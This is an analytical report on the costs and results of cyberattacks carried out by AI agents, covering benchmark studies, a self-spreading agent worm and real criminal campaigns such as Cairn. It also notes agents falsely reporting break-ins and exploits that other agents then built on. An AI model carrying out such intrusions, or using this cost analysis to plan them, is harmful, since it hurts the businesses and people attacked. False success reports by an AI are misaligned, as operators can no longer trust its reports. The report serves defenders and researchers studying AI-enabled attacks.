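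The researchers suggest some people ignored the warnings because they didn't think the account was worth the trouble, or because they shared it with others. The extension also left users to find the right page on each site and change the password themselves.

Even this partial response could hurt an attacker with thin margins. If 26% of the working passwords in the million-pair run stopped working, the attacker would have 1,850 logins to sell instead of 2,500. Income would fall by 26%, but profit would fall by 70%, from $1,188 to $359. At a success rate of 1%, profit would fall by only 31%. Both calculations assume that everyone sees the warnings and responds like the people who installed the extension, who may have been unusually careful. New leaks would also keep supplying attackers with passwords.

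The warnings were cheap to provide. The researchers estimated that serving 500,000 users would cost $85,500 a year, or about 17 cents per person.

People took more care with their most valuable accounts. Leaked username and password pairs turned up in 0.3% of logins to financial sites and 0.2% of logins to government sites, compared with 6.3% for entertainment sites. So a credential stuffer's working logins tend to be for the least valuable accounts, which helps to explain the low resale price.

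After the 2017 study, Google forced a password reset on every user whose leaked password still worked, about 52 million accounts. Among people who had recovered a hijacked account, only 3% turned on a second proof of identity, but only 2% lost the account again within the year studied, so a new password seems to have been enough for most of them.

### What agents could add

AI agents are of little use for the login attempts themselves. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens, an agent that read 5,000 tokens to fill in a login page would cost 4 cents per attempt, 20 times as much as a scripted attempt. If agents help, they will do so by adapting the software to each site or searching the accounts it opens.

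Adapting an attack to a popular site was already cheap in 2019, when a ready-made settings file cost no more than $20. An agent might make more difference on the many sites that had no such file. Google's 2019 study, which covered logins at almost 747,000 sites, found that less popular sites were more exposed. Leaked username and password pairs appeared in over 3% of logins at 15% of the less-visited sites, compared with 6% of the most visited ones.

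But small sites are also protected because few people on any leaked list have accounts there. Suppose 1,000 of the million people on a list are customers of a small shop, and 7% of them reused the leaked password. The attacker spends $2,000 on attempts and gets 70 logins, worth about $89 after commission, so the attack loses money even with a free settings file. If the attacker knew which 1,000 people to try, the attempts would cost only $2. Whether the shop was worth attacking would then depend on the cost of adapting the software, and an agent that did it for a few dollars would make the attack profitable.

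Searching the accounts looks more promising for attackers, because an account's value can change the result more than any other input. Scripts already did some of this searching. The more expensive login programs recorded balances, saved cards and past purchases. A program called WOXY, which cost $40 until someone released a free copy in 2018, searched email accounts for things like gift card codes. A language model can also find valuable things that nobody wrote a rule for.

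Carlini and colleagues paid $60–100 to search half a million Enron emails. At that rate, searching a mailbox of 5,000 messages would cost between 60 cents and $1. If the million-pair run had opened 2,500 such mailboxes, searching them all at $1 each would cost $2,500, more than all the login attempts. Suppose the search revealed that one mailbox in 100 was worth $150 instead of $1.50. Those 25 mailboxes would add about $3,160 after commission, so the attacker would gain about $660 from the search. If searching cost 10 cents per mailbox, the gain would be about $2,900.

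Agents may also make some accounts more valuable to steal. Lindemoen describes criminals hijacking the AI shopping agents that people have authorized to buy things for them. One hijacked agent may have payment details stored with several retailers, so a thief can buy from all of them before the owner notices.

Criminals have used AI to look for valuable data in at least one large campaign. Cloudflare tracked an attacker it calls GRUB1, who got into hundreds of companies' data through a chat product connected to their Salesforce customer records. The attacker used an ordinary scanning tool to find login keys in code, then asked an AI model for help with unfamiliar business software. Just before entering the companies' live systems, the attacker used AI to work out which database tables held the most valuable information. Cloudflare concludes that unsophisticated individuals can now carry out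 such high-impact breaches. This case differs from an agent searching thousands of shoppers' accounts by itself, because a person directed the work and each company's records were worth far more than a streaming login.

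## What does an agent-run attack cost in tests?

A script can try a stolen password for a fraction of a cent. Breaking in through a software flaw takes many steps, and since early 2024 researchers have been measuring what it costs to have an AI agent carry them out.

Some of the first figures came from University of Illinois researchers, who tested agents on 15 "one-day" flaws, which have been disclosed but which some users haven't yet fixed. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five tries each, while nine other models exploited none. A run cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so each success cost $8.80. The researchers put the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. An earlier Illinois study, *LLM Agents can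 Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), put the cost of breaking into a simple test website at $9.81 for an agent and about $80 for a human analyst.

The $8.80 figure depended on giving the agent a description of the flaw. Without one, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws. The study doesn't report a cost per success for these runs, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The runs took about as many steps as before, so all 75 (five per flaw) would have cost about $264. Each success would then have cost about $53 if the agent exploited that one flaw in all five runs, or $264 if it succeeded only once. That is roughly 6 to 30 times the cost with the description.

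Later Illinois work improved on this by using a team of specialized agents. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) tested the team on flaws that nobody had described to the agents. According to Socket's *Teams of LLM agents can autonomously exploit zero-day vulnerabilities*, each run cost $4.39 and 18% of runs succeeded, which works out to $24.39 per successful exploit. The researchers thought a human expert would not have cost much more.

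### Under $50 against nearly $100,000

Agents became much better value over the next year or so. In 2025, Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz built ten websites, each with a flaw modeled on a real case. An agent had to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine challenges. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost $1–10, including failed runs.

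Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) compared model costs of under $50 with close to $100,000 for human researchers. The $100,000 seems to come from bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws. Wiz lists bounties totaling $92,300 for eight of the ten original cases, including $12,000 for the challenge that none of the agents solved.

A bounty is a poor measure of what the work costs. Somebody who earned $27,500 for one flaw may have searched many other companies and found nothing. The agents, by contrast, had a website known to contain a flaw and a flag that confirmed when they had succeeded. An experienced human tester solved the challenges beforehand to check that they were fair, and that person's hours would have been a much better comparison.

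Wiz also gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without pointing them to a particular site. The agents found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2–2.5 times as much. In an investigation of a real break-in, an agent worked for about an hour without finding the way in, which a human then found in about five minutes.

Also, not every real website has an exploitable flaw. Wiz's harder challenges cost around $2 per run. If one real site in 100 had a flaw like the ones in those challenges, and the agent could exploit it half the time, each success would cost about $400.

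Some published prices cover only a small part of an attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to choose valuable files on a computer, lock, steal or destroy them, and write a personalized ransom note. A full run used 23,000 tokens, which would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices. The tests themselves used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

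The researchers' "full run" begins with the program already on the victim's computer. The prototype doesn't spread to other machines or try to evade security software, and they left out negotiating and collecting the ransom. Ordinary ransomware already locks files without human help, so the 70 cents mostly pays for a better choice of files and a more persuasive note.

The median computing cost of a verified demonstration exploit was $2.83 in a July 2026 report by Quantro Security. The median time was 11 minutes, according to the news site Forkast. The average cost could be much higher if a few exploits were very expensive.

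In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 the harder task of writing exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. They produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios, mostly in less than an hour each. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents in parallel and put the true cost closer to $150. The programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS, so exploits for them may cost far more.

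### Agents and professionals on the same network

The most useful comparison of agents with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They also tested several agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others.

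Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, and the researchers scored the first ten hours. One version cost $291, or $18 an hour, and did better than half of the ten professionals. The other cost $944, or $59 an hour, and did better than nine of them. A professional costs $60 an hour, so the stronger version was barely cheaper than a person, although the researchers emphasize the $18 rate.

The table converts these prices to a cost per confirmed flaw, assuming that everybody worked for ten hours and that the agents spent money at a steady rate.

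| | Confirmed flaws | Cost of ten hours | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ARTEMIS | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| More expensive ARTEMIS | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Average professional at $60 an hour | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |
| Average professional at the study's flat fee | 6.9 | $2,000 | $290 |

The two most productive professionals found 13 flaws each. At $60 an hour, that is $46 per flaw, less than the better agent's cost per flaw. The flaws differed in seriousness and difficulty, and each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run, so small differences in the table mean little.

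The agents' costs don't include checking their work. Of the 11 flaws that the cheaper version reported, five were invalid. If a professional at $60 an hour spent an hour checking each report, the checking would cost $660, and the cost per confirmed flaw would rise to about $140 for either version. A criminal might need less checking, because a successful break-in would confirm that the flaw was real.

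ARTEMIS also missed flaws that many of the professionals found. When the researchers later gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could do the technical work but hadn't noticed where to look. A price measured with hints therefore excludes the work of deciding where to look, which is much of the expert's job.

The ARTEMIS and Wiz figures also leave out the cost of developing the agent. GPT-5 beat five of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent. The extra performance came from supporting software that skilled people had to design. But development is a fixed cost, and attackers may not have to pay it themselves. Lin and colleagues have released ARTEMIS for anyone to use, partly so that defenders can have it.

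### Failed runs and longer runs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* shows that the cost per success, which includes spending on failed runs, can be far higher than the cost of a successful run. On one challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Successful runs cost $2.87 on average, but the cost per success was $224. On another challenge, which involved moving through a network, successful runs cost $7.15. Failed runs continued until they reached the limit, which raised the average cost of a run to $40.18. With 4.16% of runs succeeding, the cost per success was $965, about 135 times the cost of a successful run.

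Irregular introduced the measure mainly to warn against the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss an attack because it rarely succeeds. Many criminals can afford $224, even with a success rate of 1.7%.

The cost also depends on when the attacker gives up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. On difficult challenges, the cost per success fell at first as the limit rose, because very short runs hardly ever succeed. It then rose again because agents kept using tokens on runs that had already gone wrong.

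AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs limited to 2 million tokens and 30% of runs limited to 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, a success would take on average 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. An attacker with many similar targets would therefore do better with short runs. An attacker trying to get into one particular system might pay for long runs, and might have to, since about 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

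### Cheaper abilities and longer tasks

Leading models have not become much cheaper per token. In the 2024 Illinois study, GPT-4 cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 now costs $8 for input and $40 for output. But a given level of ability does get cheaper, because less expensive models catch up.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. It compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

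| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

On these tasks, DeepSeek's model did the same job as Opus 4.5 for about 2% of the price, but it was a worse substitute in longer attacks. A 100-million-token run on a simulated company network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus, but DeepSeek's model made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than Opus. These prices are based on the developers' advertised rates. AISI used other suppliers for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

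That simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Forkast reports that in July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

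If Mythos Preview's runs had cost $85 each, as Opus's did, its three successes in ten runs would have cost $283 each. A human expert at $60 an hour would cost $1,200. But a more capable model may well cost more per token, and ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. The results are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the cost per success between roughly $1,270 and $130.

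Long tasks also need far more tokens than short ones. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take. As a rough guide, it gives thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour, and billions for a week.

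Those Opus runs cost an average of 85 cents per million tokens. At that price, an hour's work that took a million tokens would cost 85 cents, and a week's work that took a billion would cost $850. A professional who charges $60 an hour would cost $2,400 for a 40-hour week. The agent would be about 70 times cheaper for the hour's work but less than three times cheaper for the week's.

However, AISI's rough guide doesn't fit well with its own statistical estimate, in which token use rises no faster than human time. By that estimate, if an hour's work took a million tokens, a week's work would take at most 40 million and cost $34. The difference matters because running costs can rise for two reasons, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or they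 may need more computing relative to what a human would charge for the same job. Only the second would make agents a worse bargain on long attacks.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a far more expensive project. Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, or nearly $1,700 an hour.

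Nobody would spend $100,000 to rob one small firm, but a flaw in a widely used signature scheme could help an attacker against everyone who relied on it. The cost of finding the flaw would be fixed and spread across all those targets. HAWK wasn't in use, so a criminal would have earned nothing from this discovery.

### Stolen computing

An attacker can avoid paying for tokens by running a model on other people's computers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that does this and works out a separate attack for each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it gained full control of 23 and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. It also read public advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

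The researchers put the attacker's marginal cost per infection at zero. The worm runs on stolen computing power, so the attacker pays nothing for tokens. But a criminal who controls a powerful graphics processor could rent it out or use it to mine cryptocurrency, and gives up that income by using it for the worm.

The worm also had high fixed costs, which the researchers didn't price. It used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Such models make many mistakes, such as retrying an attack that has already failed, so the researchers wrote elaborate software to compensate. Their network was also unusually easy to attack, because they had planted at least one flaw in every machine. On a real network, the worm would waste time on machines it couldn't infect. Even on the test network, it took a week to reach 20 machines, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017 reached hundreds of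 thousands within days.

### When a failed attempt has consequences

The worm faced no active security software. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders either, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The university network had real defenses, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US policy institute RAND, calls for tests that include active defenders.

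According to Heelan, defenders could matter more once an agent is inside a victim's network than while it is developing an exploit. An agent can develop an exploit on the attacker's own computer, where it can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing and check automatically whether it has succeeded. Inside the victim's network, one mistake may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan therefore thinks the QuickJS results are weaker evidence about agents' ability to move through a network or steal data from it, though he would be surprised if they never managed those too.

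The usual calculation of cost per success assumes that the attacker can always try again. In Irregular's network challenge, each run cost $40.18 and succeeded 4.16% of the time. Suppose a company's defenders shut the attacker out for good after three failures. Three runs would cost about $120 and give the attacker a 12% chance of getting in. If plenty of other networks were equally easy to attack, the attacker could move on to the next one, and a success would still cost $965 on average. But if the attacker wanted that particular company's data, spending more on tokens after the third failure wouldn't help.

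## What have real campaigns run by agents cost and achieved?

Real campaigns are harder to measure than laboratory tests, where researchers can count every token, because criminals don't publish what they spend or earn. Most of what investigators know about real campaigns comes from mistakes by the people who ran them.

In September 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported on a server that a criminal had used to attack online marketplaces. The server held several programs for directing AI agents, including one called Cairn. Operators control these programs through web pages, which some forget to protect with a password. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes the discovery of more than 20 unprotected Cairn control panels that probably belonged to attackers. Anyone who found the address of one could watch the agents at work.

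Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, linked 14 of the panels to a single Chinese-speaking operation, the campaign whose break-ins cost about $50 each. It began on September 25. In about three weeks, its agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and got into more than 100.

### What the agents did

Cairn needs a starting point and a goal. Its agents write what they discover on a shared board and decide what to try next as they work toward the goal. The operator can add hints along the way.

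The hacker behind the 14 panels gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions on tactics, according to Claims Journal. Software seems to have prepared much of the task list. A typical task in Fagerland's report describes its targets as real shopping sites with traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and says an automated browser had checked that they accepted orders. The hacker had therefore filtered out dead sites and fake shops, at little cost, before paying for an agent to attack.

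Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched other systems connected to the company and found a control panel with a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run their own commands on the server. A skilled person might have done the same, but not for hundreds of medium-sized shops. At $60 an hour, a professional who spent just one hour on each of the 1,200 sites would have cost $72,000.

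### How reliable is the $50 figure?

The figure of $50 per successful attempt rests on Fagerland's estimate that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. Spread over 1,200 sites, that is roughly $4 per attempt, and about 8% of the attempts succeeded. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives NorForge's own rounded figures of $5 per attempt and a 10% success rate, which also work out to $50.

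The true cost could be very different, because NorForge couldn't see how many tokens the agents used. The cost also depends on the model, and the hacker apparently used both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, in unknown proportions. In AISI's tests, 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek and about $85 with Opus.

The number of break-ins is also uncertain because agents sometimes report successes that never happened, though NorForge confirmed some of the break-ins by finding the attackers' tools on the sites. The table shows how much each uncertainty could matter, starting from 1,200 attempts and 100 break-ins.

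| Assumption | Total cost | Cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|
| NorForge's estimate | $5,000 | $50 |
| One reported break-in in five was false | $5,000 | $63 |
| The hacker also worked for 40 hours, at $60 an hour | $7,400 | $74 |
| Each attempt used 100 million tokens, at the DeepSeek price | $1,428 | $14 |
| Each attempt used 100 million tokens, at the Opus price | $102,000 | $1,020 |

The last row is probably wrong, because an attacker with a model as cheap as DeepSeek's would have little reason to spend $85 on every shop. At $5 per attempt, an agent that worked for 23 hours would cost 22 cents an hour, enough for about 18 million tokens at DeepSeek's price. An average of $5 is therefore plausible if the agents mostly used DeepSeek's model, although successful attempts may well have cost more than average.

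### What was a break-in worth?

Nobody outside the operation knows whether it made money. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to profit from it later. The hacker might have spent $5,000 and earned nothing by the time the campaign became public.

Fagerland didn't name the victims, but *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 2026) identified some of them from the same records, including three large manufacturers. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that the intruder had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack affected a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses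 also acknowledged break-ins, and the other victims didn't reply. Companies have a reason to play down breaches, but a product support site probably isn't worth much to a thief.

Access can also disappear before the hacker uses it. NorForge and Reuters have been warning the victims, and some have already removed the hacker. If half of the victims do so before the hacker can profit, each remaining break-in will have cost $100 instead of $50. The hacker might also have to share the proceeds, because the open panels displayed hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets that another criminal could have copied for free. An automated check found that 11% of them were valid.

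Other criminals did steal data they could sell. One of the hackers Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data. In another campaign, which Gambit documented in September, agents helped breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. Its AI costs are unknown, but at $50 per break-in, as in the Cairn campaign, they would total $1,250. The thieves would recover that if they earned a fifth of a cent per card. They would still have to find buyers, and banks cancel stolen cards once they notice the theft.

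In October, attackers using an autonomous agent broke into some accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the break-in affected 1.4% of its users and that some lost as much as $1,700. That is far more than $50, although the attackers didn't necessarily gain as much as the victims lost.

### How much work people still did

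Other attackers gave their agents much more help. TechRadar covers Gambit's investigation of a campaign against Mexican government agencies that ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who let Claude do almost all of the hacking. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents for some attacks and carried out others by hand. The threat-intelligence company Hunt.io describes another Chinese-speaking operator in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026).

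| Campaign | Account | Human direction | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping sites | Fagerland | Under 100 characters on tactics | Over 100 sites breached, out of 1,200 |
| 14 companies | Help Net Security | Vague orders such as "recon this" | 14 companies breached |
| Mexican government | TechRadar | More than 1,000 prompts | Huge numbers of citizens' records stolen |
| Asian governments and schools | Hunt.io | Short objectives for specialized agents | A district government, an education platform and a university breached |
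| Chinese servers, agent only | Unit 42 | One initial task | Nothing breached |
| Same hacker, by hand | Unit 42 | Ran the attacks personally | Data taken from three organizations, commands run on 11 other systems |

Only the Cairn campaign has a published estimate of what the attacker spent on AI. The reports on the other campaigns give a better idea of how much human labor the agents replaced.

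In the Mexican campaign, Claude Code wrote and ran about 75% of the commands on the agencies' computers. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, suspected Chinese state hackers had Claude Code carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations against 30 targets, according to VentureBeat.

If an agent takes over a share a of the work on each target, one person can handle 1/(1 − a) times as many targets. That is four times as many at 75%, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. This assumes that the remaining tasks take people about as long, on average, as the ones the agent took over, but people may well keep the hardest ones. Even with a tenfold increase, a team that could attack three organizations could attack only 30, while the Cairn operator could add hundreds of sites with no extra work on each.

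The attacker in the Mexican case also used AI to sort through the data from the intrusion. A custom program sent data from the agencies' servers to an OpenAI model, which produced 2,597 reports on 305 servers. The stolen data included 195 million tax records, according to Live Science. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* adds that the attacker built a system for forging tax certificates from live government data. The forgeries had invalid digital signatures but could pass a visual check. They might have been one way to make money from the records.

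In the attack on 14 companies, Claude wrote a report on each successful break-in and estimated in dollars how much the attacker could make from it. These estimates could help an inexperienced attacker decide which victims to pursue, but they are not evidence of actual income.

Some attackers were experienced. In August, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organizations. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* takes this as a sign that, for now, agents are helping experienced criminals skip the slow parts of the job rather than replacing them.

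A small group with AI help can still reach many victims if the break-ins are simple enough. In February, Claims Journal (2026) reported Amazon's finding that a few hackers had used AI to get into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network. According to VentureBeat, this took five weeks, so the group breached about 120 a week, compared with about 33 for the Cairn operator. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many firewalls the group tried. Getting into a firewall is also only the first step in attacking the network behind it.

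### Where agents failed

Unit 42 recovered the log of a session on May 7, 2026, in which a DeepSeek agent chose its own targets but had no success. The agent started with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations online, but only one ran a vulnerable version, and that one lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent concluded that Langflow wasn't worth more effort, compared ten product families by how widely people used them, and settled on n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks.

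There were 25,209 n8n installations in China alone. The agent sampled about 100, probed about 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The attack required a form that let anybody upload a file without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent checked more than 50 others before the log ended and found no such form.

Unit 42 calls this a narrow failure because only the owners' configurations protected the targets, but the sample is too small to tell whether it was narrow. With no open form found among 50 installations, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%. At 6%, about 1,500 of the installations in China would have an open form, and a more persistent agent might have found them. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of human analysis in a few minutes, which seems like an overestimate for a search that probed about 40 addresses.

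The same hacker had more success without the agent. Working by hand with ordinary scanning programs, the hacker stole data from three organizations through a flaw in a Citrix networking product and ran commands on 11 servers through a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool. Both flaws were already public. The agent could find targets and download attack code, but it picked flaws that few installations were exposed to.

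The agent also exposed the operation, even though the hacker had been careful to delete files after use. In response to an order from the hacker, it started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which let anyone on the internet read the attack scripts, target lists and access keys. An attacker who leaves an agent unsupervised also risks this kind of mistake.

Hunt.io found a different problem, which began when an agent claimed, without evidence, to have exploited a flaw in one target. Other agents treated the claim as fact and built on it, and they kept receiving tasks based on it after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. The operator had anticipated this danger and given the agents written rules requiring them to reproduce a result before accepting it. Failed tests use tokens, so a false report of success can lead to far more token use than an accurate report of failure.

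### Which campaigns become public

Many of these cases came to light because attackers left their systems or files exposed. Fagerland found open control panels, Unit 42 read files that the agent had exposed, and Hunt.io connected five open directories to one operator. Trend Micro learned about a campaign in Latin America from a badly secured server that held the attacker's conversations with the AI agent. The cases also aren't independent. Fagerland looked for Cairn panels because Gambit had found Cairn on an exposed server a month earlier.

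Attackers who secure their servers are much less likely to appear in such reports, and they may be more skilled in other ways. Fagerland saw no obvious government operations among the open panels and notes that governments presumably know how to protect a dashboard. In this respect, the public cases probably understate what agents can do when experts use them.

The success rates may be biased in the other direction, because a company has little reason to write about an attack that failed. Suppose ten campaigns each attack 1,000 sites, and one breaches 80 while the other nine breach none. If only the successful campaign becomes public, agents appear to succeed 8% of the time, when the true figure is 0.8%. Even Unit 42's account of a failed agent might not have appeared if the same hacker hadn't robbed three organizations by hand.

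This problem affects the Cairn campaign less, because the panels listed failed attempts as well as successful ones. But Cairn was by far the busiest of the operations Fagerland found, and less successful operators may have given up sooner. Cairn had also selected its targets in advance, so its 8%, though a fair measure of that campaign, is a poor guide to what the next one will achieve.

Most of the investigators also sell security products. Unit 42's report, for example, recommends several from Palo Alto Networks. This affects which findings a company emphasizes, though it doesn't make the logs false. Retellings can exaggerate the findings further. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* reports that the agent attacked about 460 targets on its own, whereas Unit 42 attributes that number to the agent and the hacker together.

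### More attacks, or better ones?

Herring, whose company WitFoo is a security vendor, argues in *AI Attack Slop* that agents have changed very little, increasing the number of attacks but not their quality. He looked at one day of attacks on WitFoo's network. AI agents made 16 of the 115 attempts. None of the 115 had succeeded, though staff were still dealing with 17. Herring compares the agents to the teenagers who wrote worms from published code in the early 2000s.

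These figures don't conflict with the Cairn campaign. If each agent had the same one-in-twelve chance of getting in, all 16 would still fail about a quarter of the time:

(11/12)^16 ≈ 0.25

A network whose owner installs updates every morning should be safer than the average shop's, so 16 failures there are even less surprising. Herring also reports that a year of data from WitFoo and its customers shows no wave of successful attacks, which is stronger evidence than a single day's data. But those organizations pay a security company to watch their networks, and many small shops don't.

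Some of the other cases support Herring on quality. The operator that Hunt.io studied relied on public attack code, leaked passwords and eight known flaws, including Shellshock, from 2014. Many of the weaknesses in the Mexican agencies were preventable. Sophos, another security company, investigated an agent's attack and found it "loud". Existing detection tools caught it.

The Cairn agents were, at least sometimes, more inventive than Herring described. Fagerland, who has nearly 30 years of experience, was impressed by the attack through the forgotten control panel and said it wasn't the work of a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's code. That is one expert's opinion of one selected example, and nobody has published a breakdown of how the agents got into the other hundred or so sites.

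Small businesses are used to scripts that try the same few tricks on everyone. A moderately capable agent that spends 23 hours looking for another way in is a more serious threat, even if every technique it uses is years old. And if agents only increased the number of attacks, with no change in the success rate, ten times as many attempts would still mean ten times as many victims.

Attackers may also be improving the quality of their attacks where defenders can't see. Sophos found one running a dozen AI agents to test ways of evading the software companies use to detect intruders. Failed tests set off no alarms at any victim, and the attacker could then use only the methods that worked.

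## Whom does it pay to attack when an attempt costs a few dollars?

The hacker behind the Cairn campaign paid roughly $4 per attempt but still selected shops by traffic. A typical task listed sites with traffic of at least 200,000, presumably because smaller shops weren't worth even $4. As attempts get cheaper, less valuable targets become worth attacking, and the number of extra targets depends on how many were just below the old limit.

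### The lowest value worth attacking

An attempt makes money on average if:

p·m·V > c

V is the value of what the target has, m is the share of it that the attacker can extract, p is the chance of success and c is the cost of the attempt. Dividing both sides by p·m gives the lowest value worth attacking:

V* = c/(p·m)

The break-even target value, V*, is the cost per success, c/p, divided by m, the share of a victim's value that the attacker extracts. An attacker who spends $50 per success and extracts a tenth of each victim's value can profit from any target worth more than $500.

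*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* uses a power law to describe how unequally value is spread. Under a power law, the number of targets worth more than V is:

N(V) = N₀·(V₀/V)^α

N₀ is the total number of targets, V₀ is the value of the least valuable one, and the exponent α sets how quickly the number of targets falls as their value rises. If the threshold V* falls by a factor of k, the number of viable targets grows by a factor of k^α. This growth stops when V* reaches V₀, because every target is then viable.

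In an invented example, there are a million firms, the poorest is worth $500 to an attacker, and the attacker can extract 10% of a firm's value. AI agents cut the cost of each successful attack from $5,000 to $50.

| Cost per success | Lowest value worth attacking | Viable firms if α = 1 | Viable firms if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| $500 | $5,000 | 100,000 | 316,000 |
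| $50 | $500 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $5 | $50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The cost falls 100-fold, so the number of firms worth attacking grows 100-fold if α is 1 and tenfold if α is 0.5. The increase is smaller with the smaller exponent because more firms were worth attacking to begin with. A further fall to $5 would make each attack more profitable but wouldn't add any targets.

The money at stake grows much less than the number of viable targets. If α is 1 and the richest firm is worth $500 million, the 10,000 firms that were already viable are worth $4.6 billion in total. The 990,000 new ones add $2.3 billion, or about $2,300 each. The number of viable targets grows 100-fold, but their total value rises by only half.

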